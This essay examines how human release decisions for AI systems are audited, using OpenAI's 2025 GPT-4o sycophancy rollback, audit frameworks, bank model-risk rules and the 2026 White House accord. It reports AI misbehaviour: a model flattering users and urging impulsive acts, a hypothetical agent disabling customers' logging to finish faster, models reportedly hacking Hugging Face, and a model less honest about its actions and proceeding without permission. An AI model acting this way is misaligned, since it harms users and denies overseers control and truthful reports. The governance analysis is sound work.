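# Reviewing the Human Decisions Behind AI Deployment

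## Which human decisions are under review, and what system tests leave out

People decide whether an AI system goes into use, who may use it, which warnings lead to action and when to overrule its output. Most scrutiny of AI has focused on the systems themselves, with researchers and regulators testing what a model can do and how it behaves. A smaller literature proposes examining the decisions and the people and bodies accountable for them. *Deployment* here means putting an AI system to use, whether by public release, inside the company that built it or in another organisation's work. A *release decision* is a decision to deploy, delay, restrict or withdraw a system.

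### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that ran its chatbot ChatGPT, and reversed the decision within days. At the time 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives the timeline. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the staff watching early use could see the fault. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's words, and on Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

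Before launch, the update's offline evaluations, fixed sets of questions on things like mathematics, coding and conversation, "generally looked good". The A/B test, in which a small group of users got the new version and the company compared their reactions with other people's, also looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do. No test in the launch process tracked sycophancy, though OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's Model Spec, which states how its models should behave, discouraged it.

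Experienced staff had also tried the model by hand, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh good test results against the doubts of a few people who could not quantify them. It launched the model because users in the trial had liked it, and a week later wrote that launching had been "the wrong call".

OpenAI's account doesn't identify who made the decision beyond "we decided". *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a Khaleej Times reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that engineers first picked the candidates with the best scores for intelligence and safety. The winner of the A/B test, which staff called HH, also brought users back more often. The Decoder, summarising the same investigation, writes that the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing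 it, but management approved it anyway. OpenAI, however, writes that hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Overruling a specific fault reported by the team whose job was to find it is much worse than discounting testers' vague unease. A *decision record*, meaning what people wrote down at the time about the options, evidence, objections and reasons, would help show which of the two OpenAI did.

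After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised new tests, including one for sycophancy, and an optional trial phase for users willing to give feedback before launch. It also changed its rules for approving launches so that deception, unreliability and other faults of behaviour would be grounds for blocking one, and it committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals even when A/B results look good.

### Conformity checks and governance audits

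A *conformity check* is a test of whether a system or its documents meet a stated technical or legal requirement. The European Union's AI Act contains a formal version for high-risk systems. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) explains that assessors review the technical documentation, look for proper risk management procedures and run tests. For some systems, including biometric ones, the assessor is an independent organisation designated by a member state.

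A *governance audit* examines how an organisation makes, supervises and answers for its decisions about AI. It overlaps somewhat with a conformity assessment, since a conformity assessor may also read a company's procedures. But the assessor checks whether the procedures meet the requirement, while a governance auditor examines what people did with them.

By OpenAI's account, the April update failed none of the tests that could have stopped it, so a conformity check against the company's launch criteria would have found no problem. A governance auditor would have started with the gap between the Model Spec and the tests, and with whether anyone who doubted the model had the authority to hold it back. Given what the company knew beforehand, the decision looks poor. Staff knew of the risk, no launch test covered it, and the one check that could detect it produced a warning. It matters that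 this judgement does not depend on the public reaction, because people rate a decision more harshly once it has turned out badly. In defence of whoever approved the launch, few updates would go out if a few uneasy testers were always enough to stop one. A reviewer would want evidence that somebody had weighed that tradeoff, but the only reason in OpenAI's account is that users liked the model.

### The decision points in a system's life

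Release is one decision among several. The table sets out the main ones, with questions a reviewer could put at each.

| Decision point | Authority | Information | Reasoning | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the purpose | Who decided what the system is for? | What did they know about its likely users? | Why these uses and no narrower ones? | Who checks that actual use still fits? |
| Accepting a risk threshold | Who may accept the remaining risk? | Which harms did the tests leave unmeasured? | Why this level? | When does someone revisit it? |
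| Releasing | Who can approve, and who can refuse? | Did objections reach that person intact? | Why did the case for release outweigh the case against? | What conditions came with approval? |
| Granting exceptions | Who may waive a rule? | Did they know what the rule guards against? | Why here, and would they do it again? | When does the waiver lapse? |
| Supervising outputs | Can the person checking an output overrule it alone? | What can that person see besides the output? | On what grounds do they accept or overrule? | Who studies the pattern of overrulings? |
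| Responding to warnings | Who has to act on a warning? | How soon did it reach them? | Why did they act, or wait? | Did whoever raised it get an answer? |
| Reporting incidents | Who decides that an event counts as an incident? | What did they know of its scale? | Why did they report it, or keep quiet? | What changed afterwards? |
| Withdrawing | Who can pull the system without asking permission? | Which signs would make them do it? | Why withdraw it and not restrict it? | Does the replacement have the same fault? |

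The history of GPT-4o provides some of the answers. Its purpose had shifted without anyone quite deciding to change it. OpenAI wrote that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus. The risk threshold depended partly on how OpenAI classified its evaluations. It had evaluations of deception and hallucination but used them mostly to track progress, so a bad result did not directly block a launch. A reviewer would ask who classified them that way and why.

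The missing piece at the release is the *decision right*, the recognised authority of a named person or body to approve, refuse or stop something. In some companies a release committee or the board holds it. The testers could evidently raise doubts, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they could refuse the launch. The launch needed no exception, because no rule yet gave the testers' doubts any weight in the decision. A similar launch now would break a commitment OpenAI made in May 2025, and a reviewer could ask to see the waiver.

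Supervision meant monitoring early use and feedback in bulk, because nobody reads ChatGPT's answers one by one before users do. A bank or hospital that uses AI output in its own work may appoint a *human overseer*, who checks individual outputs and can overrule them.

Warnings had come in before the launch. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), another reprint of the New York Times investigation, reports that in March chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received a series of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. A reviewer would need internal messages and interviews to find out whether anyone connected those emails with the April update.

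OpenAI's reporting was uneven. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) found its first explanation "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage. Outsiders have since sought more than OpenAI chose to publish. According to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026), 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed the company in June 2026 for records on sycophancy, child safety and other matters. OpenAI withdrew the update quickly, but The Decoder notes that the restored March version also had sycophancy problems.

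### Three layers of audit

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) set out the scheme that later writers build on. It combined three existing traditions into one procedure for large language models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. IT auditors had long examined organisations, computer scientists had tested models, and certifiers had checked products before sale.

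Their *governance audits* examine the company that builds the model. Auditors review its governance structures, compile a dated record of design choices and tests, and map who is responsible for what, which requires access to premises, documents and staff. *Model audits* come after initial training and before release, and test qualities such as robustness and truthfulness. *Application audits* examine products built on the model. Auditors check whether a product's purpose is lawful and fits the model's intended use, then assess how the product affects its users over time. Each layer informs the others. Application auditors use the limits found in a model audit to decide what to look for, and governance auditors check whether problems with applications are reported back to the developers. In the GPT-4o case, a sycophancy test belongs to the model layer, a study of distressed users to the application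 layer, and the decision to launch despite the testers' doubts to the governance layer.

The scheme leaves out governance audits of the firms that build on a model. Mökander and colleagues considered such audits but decided that the firms were too numerous and scattered for them to be practical. An auditor may therefore examine the product that a hospital or welfare office uses without anyone examining how the hospital or office decided to use it.

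Later work divides the levels differently. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) covers auditors inside the company who report to its board. It keeps the model and governance levels but puts the surrounding system (access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response) between them. Its governance level includes decision rights, release gates and the routes by which staff escalate concerns. The paper rates this level the cheapest to audit and the slowest to go out of date, because governance structures change less often than models do.

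Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want outside auditors to study the whole company, including its computing hardware. At the second of their four levels of assurance, auditors read release checklists, escalation logs and decision records, and interview staff to learn how decisions made in practice differ from policy. They found little of this when they surveyed the field in December 2025. Outside assessments dealt mostly with technical systems, often only with models. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, keeps the original three scopes and writes that a governance auditor tries to establish "who knew what, where, and when".

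### The objection that only behaviour does harm

One objection to reviewing human decisions is that auditors should measure system behaviour instead, because people are harmed by what a system does, and a model may be dangerous or harmless however carefully its release was decided. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) is close to this view, with audit targets that range from function and security to large-scale impact, all classed as system behaviour and its effects. The GPT-4o case also seems to support the objection, because a test was missing and OpenAI added it. Mökander and colleagues concede that governance audits act only indirectly on most of the risks they list, including discrimination and misinformation. They also wrote in 2023 that empirical research had yet to show that the governance mechanisms available for language models worked.

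People choose the tests, set the thresholds and decide what to do about a failure. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) shows how much choice goes into even a purely technical test. Its example is the risk that a model discloses personal data, here email addresses, that someone has entered into its context. In published results, an old model, GPT-4-0314, disclosed the data in 0% of trials when it was shown no examples of a model doing so, 51% after one example and 84% after three. The taxonomy's scale converts these rates into severities of 1, 4 and 5 out of 5, and the grade is based on the worst of them.

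An auditor who had run only the first probe would have recorded trivial concern, and one who had averaged all three would have reported 45%, which describes none of them. Setting the thresholds also involves choices. Disclosure reaches the top severity at 60%, but the threshold is 30% when a model repeats data memorised in training, because the user has no idea of the exposure. Galdon Clavell and colleagues say that the bands "encode a judgment". Their reasons are sensible, but a reviewer can ask for them only if the job includes examining that choice.

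Brundage and colleagues add that an audit can be right about what it examined but still lead to a wrong conclusion about the company. They call this an abstraction error. The public product may be well controlled while an internal tool with wider permissions is not, or the configuration may change after the test. Such a change can be as small as a new system prompt, which was OpenAI's first repair to GPT-4o. Knowing who wrote a safety document, and under what incentives, also helps an auditor judge how far to trust it.

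Mökander and colleagues cite a case in which researchers found that commercial image-recognition systems classified gender less accurately for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. The vendors quickly improved the systems once the findings were out, which suggests that the problem was inadequate risk management rather than a limit of the technology.

Having outsiders choose the tests and thresholds would probably improve the measurement, but someone would still have to decide what happens after a bad result. In 2025 OpenAI was already evaluating deception, but the result could not directly block a launch. Citing a Wall Street Journal report, Pearl (2026) writes in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that in September 2026 the company cancelled a model due out in October. The model had become less honest about its own actions and more willing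 to proceed without permission, though it had improved in other ways. Its test scores alone cannot show whether the rule adopted after GPT-4o led to the cancellation or the regressions were too large to ignore under any rule.

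## Who inside an organisation decides and who answers for it

A company should decide in advance who has each of four rights: to propose a release, to block it, to hear an appeal against a block, and to accept the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. The people who tested GPT-4o by hand could give an opinion but not block the launch, so OpenAI could go ahead without anyone having to overrule them. If one of them had been able to block it, the launch would have waited until someone more senior lifted the block, and that person would have been responsible for the result. The right to accept residual risk is the easiest of the four to leave vague, because a product can ship without anyone exercising it.

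### One release, step by step

Suppose a company wants to sell an AI agent that runs code on its customers' computers. The head of product proposes a release on 1 June. The safety team tests the agent on 200 tasks and finds that in three of them it switched off the customer's logging software to finish faster. The head of security, who has the right to block the release, does so. The head of product appeals to the chief executive, who approves a release to 500 customers on the condition that the company first adds an alarm for disabled logging. The chief executive also signs a page accepting the remaining risk, and the board's safety committee gets a copy. Each step has a named person responsible for it, and a reviewer could reconstruct the decision in an afternoon.

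The same release can go wrong without anybody lying or breaking a rule. The safety team's report passes through two managers and reaches the chief executive as "minor logging issues, under 2%". The head of security is on leave, and the company treats two days' silence as consent, so nobody blocks the release. The minutes record that "the committee was comfortable proceeding", without naming anyone. Product and security staff each assume the other team is responsible for the alarm. Then in August a sales manager raises the limit from 500 customers to 50,000 by changing a setting, which the company doesn't count as a release decision.

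If each customer runs 20 tasks a day and the trial rate of 1.5% holds, the original release meant about 150 incidents of disabled logging a day, rising to 15,000 after August. Even the figure of 150 was uncertain, because three failures in 200 trials are compatible with a true rate between roughly 0.3% and 4%. A reviewer who looked only at the June meeting would miss the most consequential decision. The obvious fix is for the company to write limits into the approval (how many customers, which permissions, which version) and treat anything beyond them as a new release decision.

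Something similar may have happened at OpenAI in 2026. The company's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the New York Times later reported that staff had warned about the models' cybersecurity months earlier. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, summarises the report as saying that the company ignored these concerns and that executives pushed for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that executives "brushed aside" the warnings. A reviewer would want to know whether the warnings reached anyone with authority. If they didn't, the fault lies in how the company routes them, but if an executive read them and went ahead anyway, that executive made a decision and can explain it.

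### The three lines model and effective challenge

Large companies often organise this kind of checking using the *three lines model*, which the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, revised in 2020. Operating teams build and run the product and manage its risks from day to day. Risk and compliance staff set limits, monitor the operating teams and challenge them. Internal audit examines whether both groups are doing their jobs and reports to the board, not to the managers it examines. In the imaginary company, internal auditors would have taken no part in the June release, but some months later they would have asked why the company had treated silence as consent.

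Jonas Schuett, in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), argued that AI developers could use the three lines model to find gaps in their risk coverage and to help their boards oversee management. Banks had already used the model, in some cases with poor results. The UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, reporting in 2013 on the failures behind the financial crisis, concluded that the three lines had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Responsibilities had blurred, and risk and audit staff had lacked the status to challenge the staff who brought in revenue.

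In 2011, US bank regulators issued guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from relying on a faulty or misused quantitative model. They asked banks to subject models to *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis by informed people who could both find a model's limitations and get changes made. The emphasis on getting changes made distinguishes effective challenge from ordinary expert review.

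JPMorgan Chase had internal reviewers for its risk models, but nobody enforced a condition they set in 2012. That January, they approved a new way of measuring risk for a trading unit in the bank's Chief Investment Office, which cut the unit's reported risk by about half. According to the bank's own task force, which reported in 2013, the reviewers knew that the calculation depended on error-prone manual spreadsheets and approved it on the understanding that the unit would automate them. The unit never did. Its trades lost more than $6 billion that year. The model didn't cause the trades, but it hid how much risk the traders were taking.

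Three regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026 and issued the new text with a covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the principle of effective challenge. The people doing it need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about change. Internal auditors should generally judge whether the bank's model risk practices are rigorous rather than repeat the validators' work. The guidance sensibly allows for exceptions. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it, but should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people concerned about them, and restrict or monitor its use.

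The revision, however, is a disappointment for anyone hoping to borrow this regime for AI. It sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing, so a bank that deploys a chatbot has to rely on its general risk practices.

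One of the three regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, has since produced a separate framework for its bank examiners. OCC (2026) covers uses of AI from credit decisions to customer service, and includes agents. It calls AI "Super Intelligence", the term that President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to use instead of "artificial intelligence". It has sections on human control, on governance and accountability, and on internal audit and independent challenge, and it includes an illustrative method for sorting systems into risk tiers. The framework therefore gives examiners a basis for asking about effective challenge to a bank's AI agents, which the April guidance alone would not have given them.

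### The White House accord

No comparable guidance covers the companies that build frontier models in the United States. They have the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a one-page text that Trump and six executives signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six as Elon Musk (xAI), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sundar Pichai (Google) and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

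The accord calls for "four layers of controls and audits" but gives no dates. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its wording at length. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some dates, which Stan (2026) reports from the White House statement in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By then SpaceX, xAI's parent, had replaced xAI in the list of companies.

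| Layer | What each company undertakes | Dates agreed in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Ensure that the controls work as intended and that someone corrects any faults | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
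| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work as intended | Hire one by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the work |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the control teams and the auditors, receive their reports and ensure that someone corrects any faults | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

All of this is voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. Duball notes that no one announced a way to enforce it, and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, though according to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. One of the December dates is only a target. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" have a board committee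 meet by the end of January.

Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, has made the best-known objection. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could therefore help design a company's controls and then assess them, and two developers could keep the same promise with reviews of very different rigour. The gap is real, although Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules about who may audit.

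The order of the dates is also a problem, because each company must hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for its controls. The auditor will therefore agree to assess controls against standards that may not exist yet. "Operating as intended" is also a low bar when the company itself decides what is intended. The launch tests for GPT-4o operated as OpenAI intended, but OpenAI had not intended them to catch sycophancy. An external review that kept strictly to the accord's wording would be closer to a conformity check against the company's own standards than to a governance audit.

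The internal team's role is also unclear. It is meant to ensure that controls work and that faults are corrected, which sounds like risk and compliance work. But the board committee is supposed to hear from "internal" auditors too, and the accord provides for no other internal body. If one team does both jobs, it will audit its own monitoring. No layer gives a named person the right to stop a release, although a board committee that must see faults corrected could reasonably claim that power.

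### Commitment 8 of the EU Code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is much more exact about who does what. It is voluntary as well, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is enforced with fines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Commitment 8 in that chapter concerns systemic risks, roughly the large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. Under it, a developer should allocate four responsibilities across the organisation. A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees the whole process. Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product, own the risk and manage the response to serious incidents. A different executive, such as a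 chief risk officer, supports and monitors them. Someone such as a head of internal audit gives the overseeing body assurance that the process is adequate.

The suggested allocation of responsibility adds board oversight to the three lines model. Its most useful rule is that the executive who monitors the risk must not also run research or product development. A company that follows the allocation is presumed to have met this part of the commitment, and smaller companies may give the oversight role to a single board member. The developer must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power to do the work. A further measure deals with culture. Signs of a healthy culture include that staff can challenge decisions and that the company does not retaliate against those who raise concerns.

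Commitment 8 allocates responsibility for managing risk, but it leaves the company to work out whose decision stands when the risk officer and the head of product disagree about a launch.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The three developers have published frameworks that describe, in varying detail, how they decide. The table draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, both in their spring 2025 versions, and on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025. Companies revise these documents often; Anthropic, for instance, rewrote its policy in February 2026 and added regular risk reports.

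| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the case | Staff who write reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards | Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders | Staff who test for critical capabilities and draw up a response plan |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | One or more internal councils |
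| Who sits above them | Board, with the Long-Term Benefit Trust informed | Board's Safety and Security Committee, which can reverse a decision | Google and Alphabet management |
| Who controls the board | The trust elects a majority | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors | Alphabet's shareholders, with its founders holding most votes |

OpenAI's framework is the clearest about residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk. The group cannot block a release itself. That power belongs to the Safety and Security Committee, which since the company's restructuring in October 2025 has been a committee of the foundation, not of the business it controls. Under terms that OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general, the committee can halt a release even when the model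 falls within the company's risk thresholds. That would have mattered in a case like GPT-4o, where the model passed. But the committee can only stop what it hears about, and under the framework it hears about severe risks such as biological weapons and cyberattack. OpenAI did not track sycophancy under the framework. Apart from the committee's chair, the foundation's directors at the time of the restructuring also sat on the board of the business, so the two boards were less separate than the organisation chart suggests.

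Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to agree that a model's safeguards were adequate. They then had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the trust before deployment, a weaker requirement than asking for their consent. In October 2024 the company made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, the Responsible Scaling Officer. He has the standing to get things changed, but a chief science officer is close to the research that creates the risk, and the EU Code calls for the monitoring executive to be at some distance from that research. Anthropic could satisfy the Code by giving the monitoring role to someone else.

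Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to keep the company's board from answering only to investors. Its trustees elect a majority of the directors and may not directly hold company stock, though the trust's terms can be amended.

The trustees' power to elect directors does not let them decide on releases. They can replace directors who tolerate reckless launches, and directors can replace the chief executive, but that takes months and a release takes days. The trust probably matters more as a constant threat to replace leaders than as a check on any one model.

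Google DeepMind has the least definite published structure of the three. Its framework assigns approval of response plans to corporate bodies "such as" its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council and Google's Trust and Compliance Council, but doesn't specify which has the final say. Google may well have decided this internally, but an outsider reading the framework after an incident couldn't tell which council was responsible, and each could reasonably refer questions to the other two.

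### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands* in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), using the case of the Therac-25.

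Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave six patients massive overdoses, several of them fatal. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the causes in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). The company had reused software from earlier machines but left out the hardware interlocks that had stopped the beam when the software erred. Its safety analysis before launch mostly ignored software faults. Cryptic messages such as "Malfunction 54" appeared so often without harm to patients that operators had learned to continue treatment. When hospitals reported injuries, the company replied that the machine could not have given an overdose.

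A programmer, some engineers, a safety analyst, managers, operators and regulators all had a part in the deaths. Most of them did something that looked tolerable from their position. No single bad act explains the deaths, and investigators who insisted on finding one would probably have blamed the programmer, whose errors had done little damage while the interlocks were in place.

### The moral crumple zone

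People can also be too quick to hold one person responsible. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes cases in which people blame a human operator who had only limited control over what an automated system did. The term comes from cars, where the crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the operator nearest to the system may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

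In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber in 2019. In 2020 they charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. A few months before the crash, it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It did little to check whether the remaining drivers watched the road, although people who monitor a machine that usually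 works can be expected to get bored and stop paying attention.

The case doesn't fit Elish's idea perfectly, because the driver had some control. The board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and thought that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision as contributing causes. So the driver and the people who designed the job were both at fault, but only the driver faced a criminal charge.

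### Would one responsible name help?

Naming one responsible person in advance is the usual remedy for the problem of many hands, and it helps. If Atomic Energy of Canada had made one executive personally answerable for releasing the Therac-25, that executive would have had a strong reason to ask why the interlocks had been removed and why the safety analysis left out the software. In the imaginary release, a person named as responsible for the alarm would almost certainly have got it built. Reviewers also know whom to interview first when someone has been named, and company law sometimes imposes duties on such people.

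Having a single owner helps less after something has gone wrong. Thompson noticed that political leaders often "take responsibility" for a disaster with few consequences for themselves, and that doing so can cut short any inquiry into who did what. A chief executive who takes responsibility for every release can do the same. Thompson preferred to judge each person by their own contribution, including what they knew and whether they could have acted differently. For AI releases, this favours naming several people, each responsible for a particular decision, over making one person responsible for everything. A single owner also cannot act on warnings that never reach them, and the manufacturer's staff spent most of two years explaining warnings away.

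Naming one responsible person can make the crumple zone problem worse. Uber had in effect done this by making the safety driver responsible for the car's safety on the road, although the driver had no say over the braking system, the software or the number of people in the car. A company can create the same problem at a senior level by appointing a head of AI safety who signs every release but cannot refuse one. The conditions for effective challenge are a fair test of any such post, because a person without expertise, independence or the influence to change the outcome has no real decision to answer for. In Uber's case, the test suggests that responsibility lies with whoever approved cutting the crew to one rather than with the driver.

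## How a governance audit is carried out

No standard procedure exists for auditing an organisation's decisions about AI. Auditors can borrow one from finance and government, where they have long used records and interviews to check whether people did what they were supposed to do.

### The steps

The auditor and the client first agree on a scope and a set of criteria. The scope might be every release decision a developer made last year, or one hospital's use of one diagnostic tool. It needs careful wording, because an audit of "public releases" would miss a model that staff have been using internally for months. The criteria are the rules the auditor will apply, such as a company's safety framework, its approval policy or a law. The auditor and client should settle both before the auditor sees any evidence, so that neither is tempted to choose criteria that suit the result.

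The auditors next map who has the right to make each decision. The organisation chart shows who officially holds each right, and the auditors can check this against practice by asking when each right was last used. A head of safety who has not blocked a release in three years may have had no reason to, or may believe that trying would be futile or risky.

The auditor then chooses a sample of decisions. Suppose a company made 60 release decisions in a year and overrode an objection in six of them. An auditor who picks ten at random has a 32% chance of missing all six, so it is better to take every recorded override and a random sample of the rest. This sample will still miss decisions that the company left off its list. To test the list, the auditor can look for the approval behind each change in the live system's log. This check would catch, for example, a sales manager who raised a customer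 limit by changing a setting without approval.

For each decision in the sample, the auditor reconstructs what happened and when. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sorts the available evidence into four tiers. Structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows how a company means to govern itself. Procedural evidence includes approval emails and internal reports. Operational evidence comes from interviewing staff, reading message threads and sitting in on meetings. Technical evidence comes from test results and system logs. Structural evidence is easy and safe to share, but it can't show whether staff still follow the official process. Message threads can show this, but staff who expect an auditor to read them may move sensitive conversations elsewhere.

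To fill gaps in the written record, the auditor should interview people one at a time, before any of them has heard the others' accounts, and ask what they knew at the time of the decision before showing them any documents. Homewood and colleagues list several reasons why employees hold back: they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, worry about breaching confidentiality agreements, or stand to gain from a launch. Private interviews help with the fear of retaliation, and management can ease worries about confidentiality by stating clearly what staff may tell the auditor.

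The auditor waits until this point to compare practice with policy. Staff may have followed the policy, departed from it with a recorded exception, or departed from it without one. Sometimes the policy did not cover the point, and the finding is then about whoever wrote the policy.

US government auditing standards build a finding from four elements: the criterion, the condition the auditor found, its cause and its effect. In the sales manager's case, the criterion was a limit of 500 customers, and the condition was a product with 50,000. The cause was that the company didn't treat a changed setting as a release decision, and the effect was a hundredfold increase in exposure to a known fault. Leaving out the cause usually leads to a useless recommendation, in this case to remind sales staff of the limit.

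A report should also include the information readers need to judge how far to trust it. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, scored 20 reports on evaluations of frontier models from 0 to 2 for how fully they described the circumstances of the evaluation. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators had tested, but 0.35 for the access and resources they had, and 0.15 for how they had been chosen and paid. Those reports were mostly technical, and readers of a governance audit need the missing information even more, since they can't repeat an interview as they might rerun a test.

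Last, the auditor returns to check whether the company has fixed the faults. This step is easy to skip. At JPMorgan Chase, for example, nobody checked whether the trading unit had automated its spreadsheets. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company could delay certain releases until it complies in key areas it named in advance. However, they would let the company ignore findings it disagrees with, which makes the proposal much weaker. A more modest option is for the company to respond publicly to every recommendation. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it asked outsiders to review how it had estimated the worst harm a malicious user could do with the model. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had declined the others.

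### What a decision record should hold

A governance audit is much easier if someone recorded the decision properly when it was made. The entries in the table are invented, but those in the middle column are typical of committee minutes.

| Item | Entry of little use | Entry a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Options | "Proceed to launch" | Launch to everyone; launch to 500 customers; wait six weeks for a fix |
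| Evidence | "Testing satisfactory" | Test report, version 3, 2 June: three failures in 200 tasks; no tasks over an hour tried |
| Probability estimates | "Low risk" | Chance of a serious incident within three months: product team 5%, head of security 25% |
| Dissent | "Robust discussion" | The objection in the objector's own words, with a reply |
| Conditions | "Subject to monitoring" | Alarm for disabled logging live before launch; no more than 500 customers |
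| Signatory | "The committee" | The chief executive, by name, 5 June, 16:10 |

The version number matters because teams revise test reports, and a later version may contain information that nobody had at the time of the decision. Auditors also need a list of the options, because a decision to launch looks different if the alternative was cancelling the product rather than delaying it by six weeks.

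Organisations leave out probability estimates more often than any other item. Auditors can learn little from a single estimate, since an event with a 5% chance does sometimes happen, but they can learn more from a series. If a company approves 12 releases at a stated risk of 5% each and three go wrong, the estimates were probably too low. If the estimates were accurate and the risks independent, three or more releases would fail only about 2% of the time.

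US federal agencies must already keep something like this record for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) lists what the required impact assessment covers: the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its possible effects on the public, its costs and the dates for reassessment. The assessment also includes the results of a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system, and the signature of the person accepting the risk. These last two requirements cover dissent and the signatory rather well, but an official can sign without quantifying the risk.

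Better forms can only do so much, because people who expect an auditor to read a record may write it to protect themselves.

### Recorded exceptions and waivers

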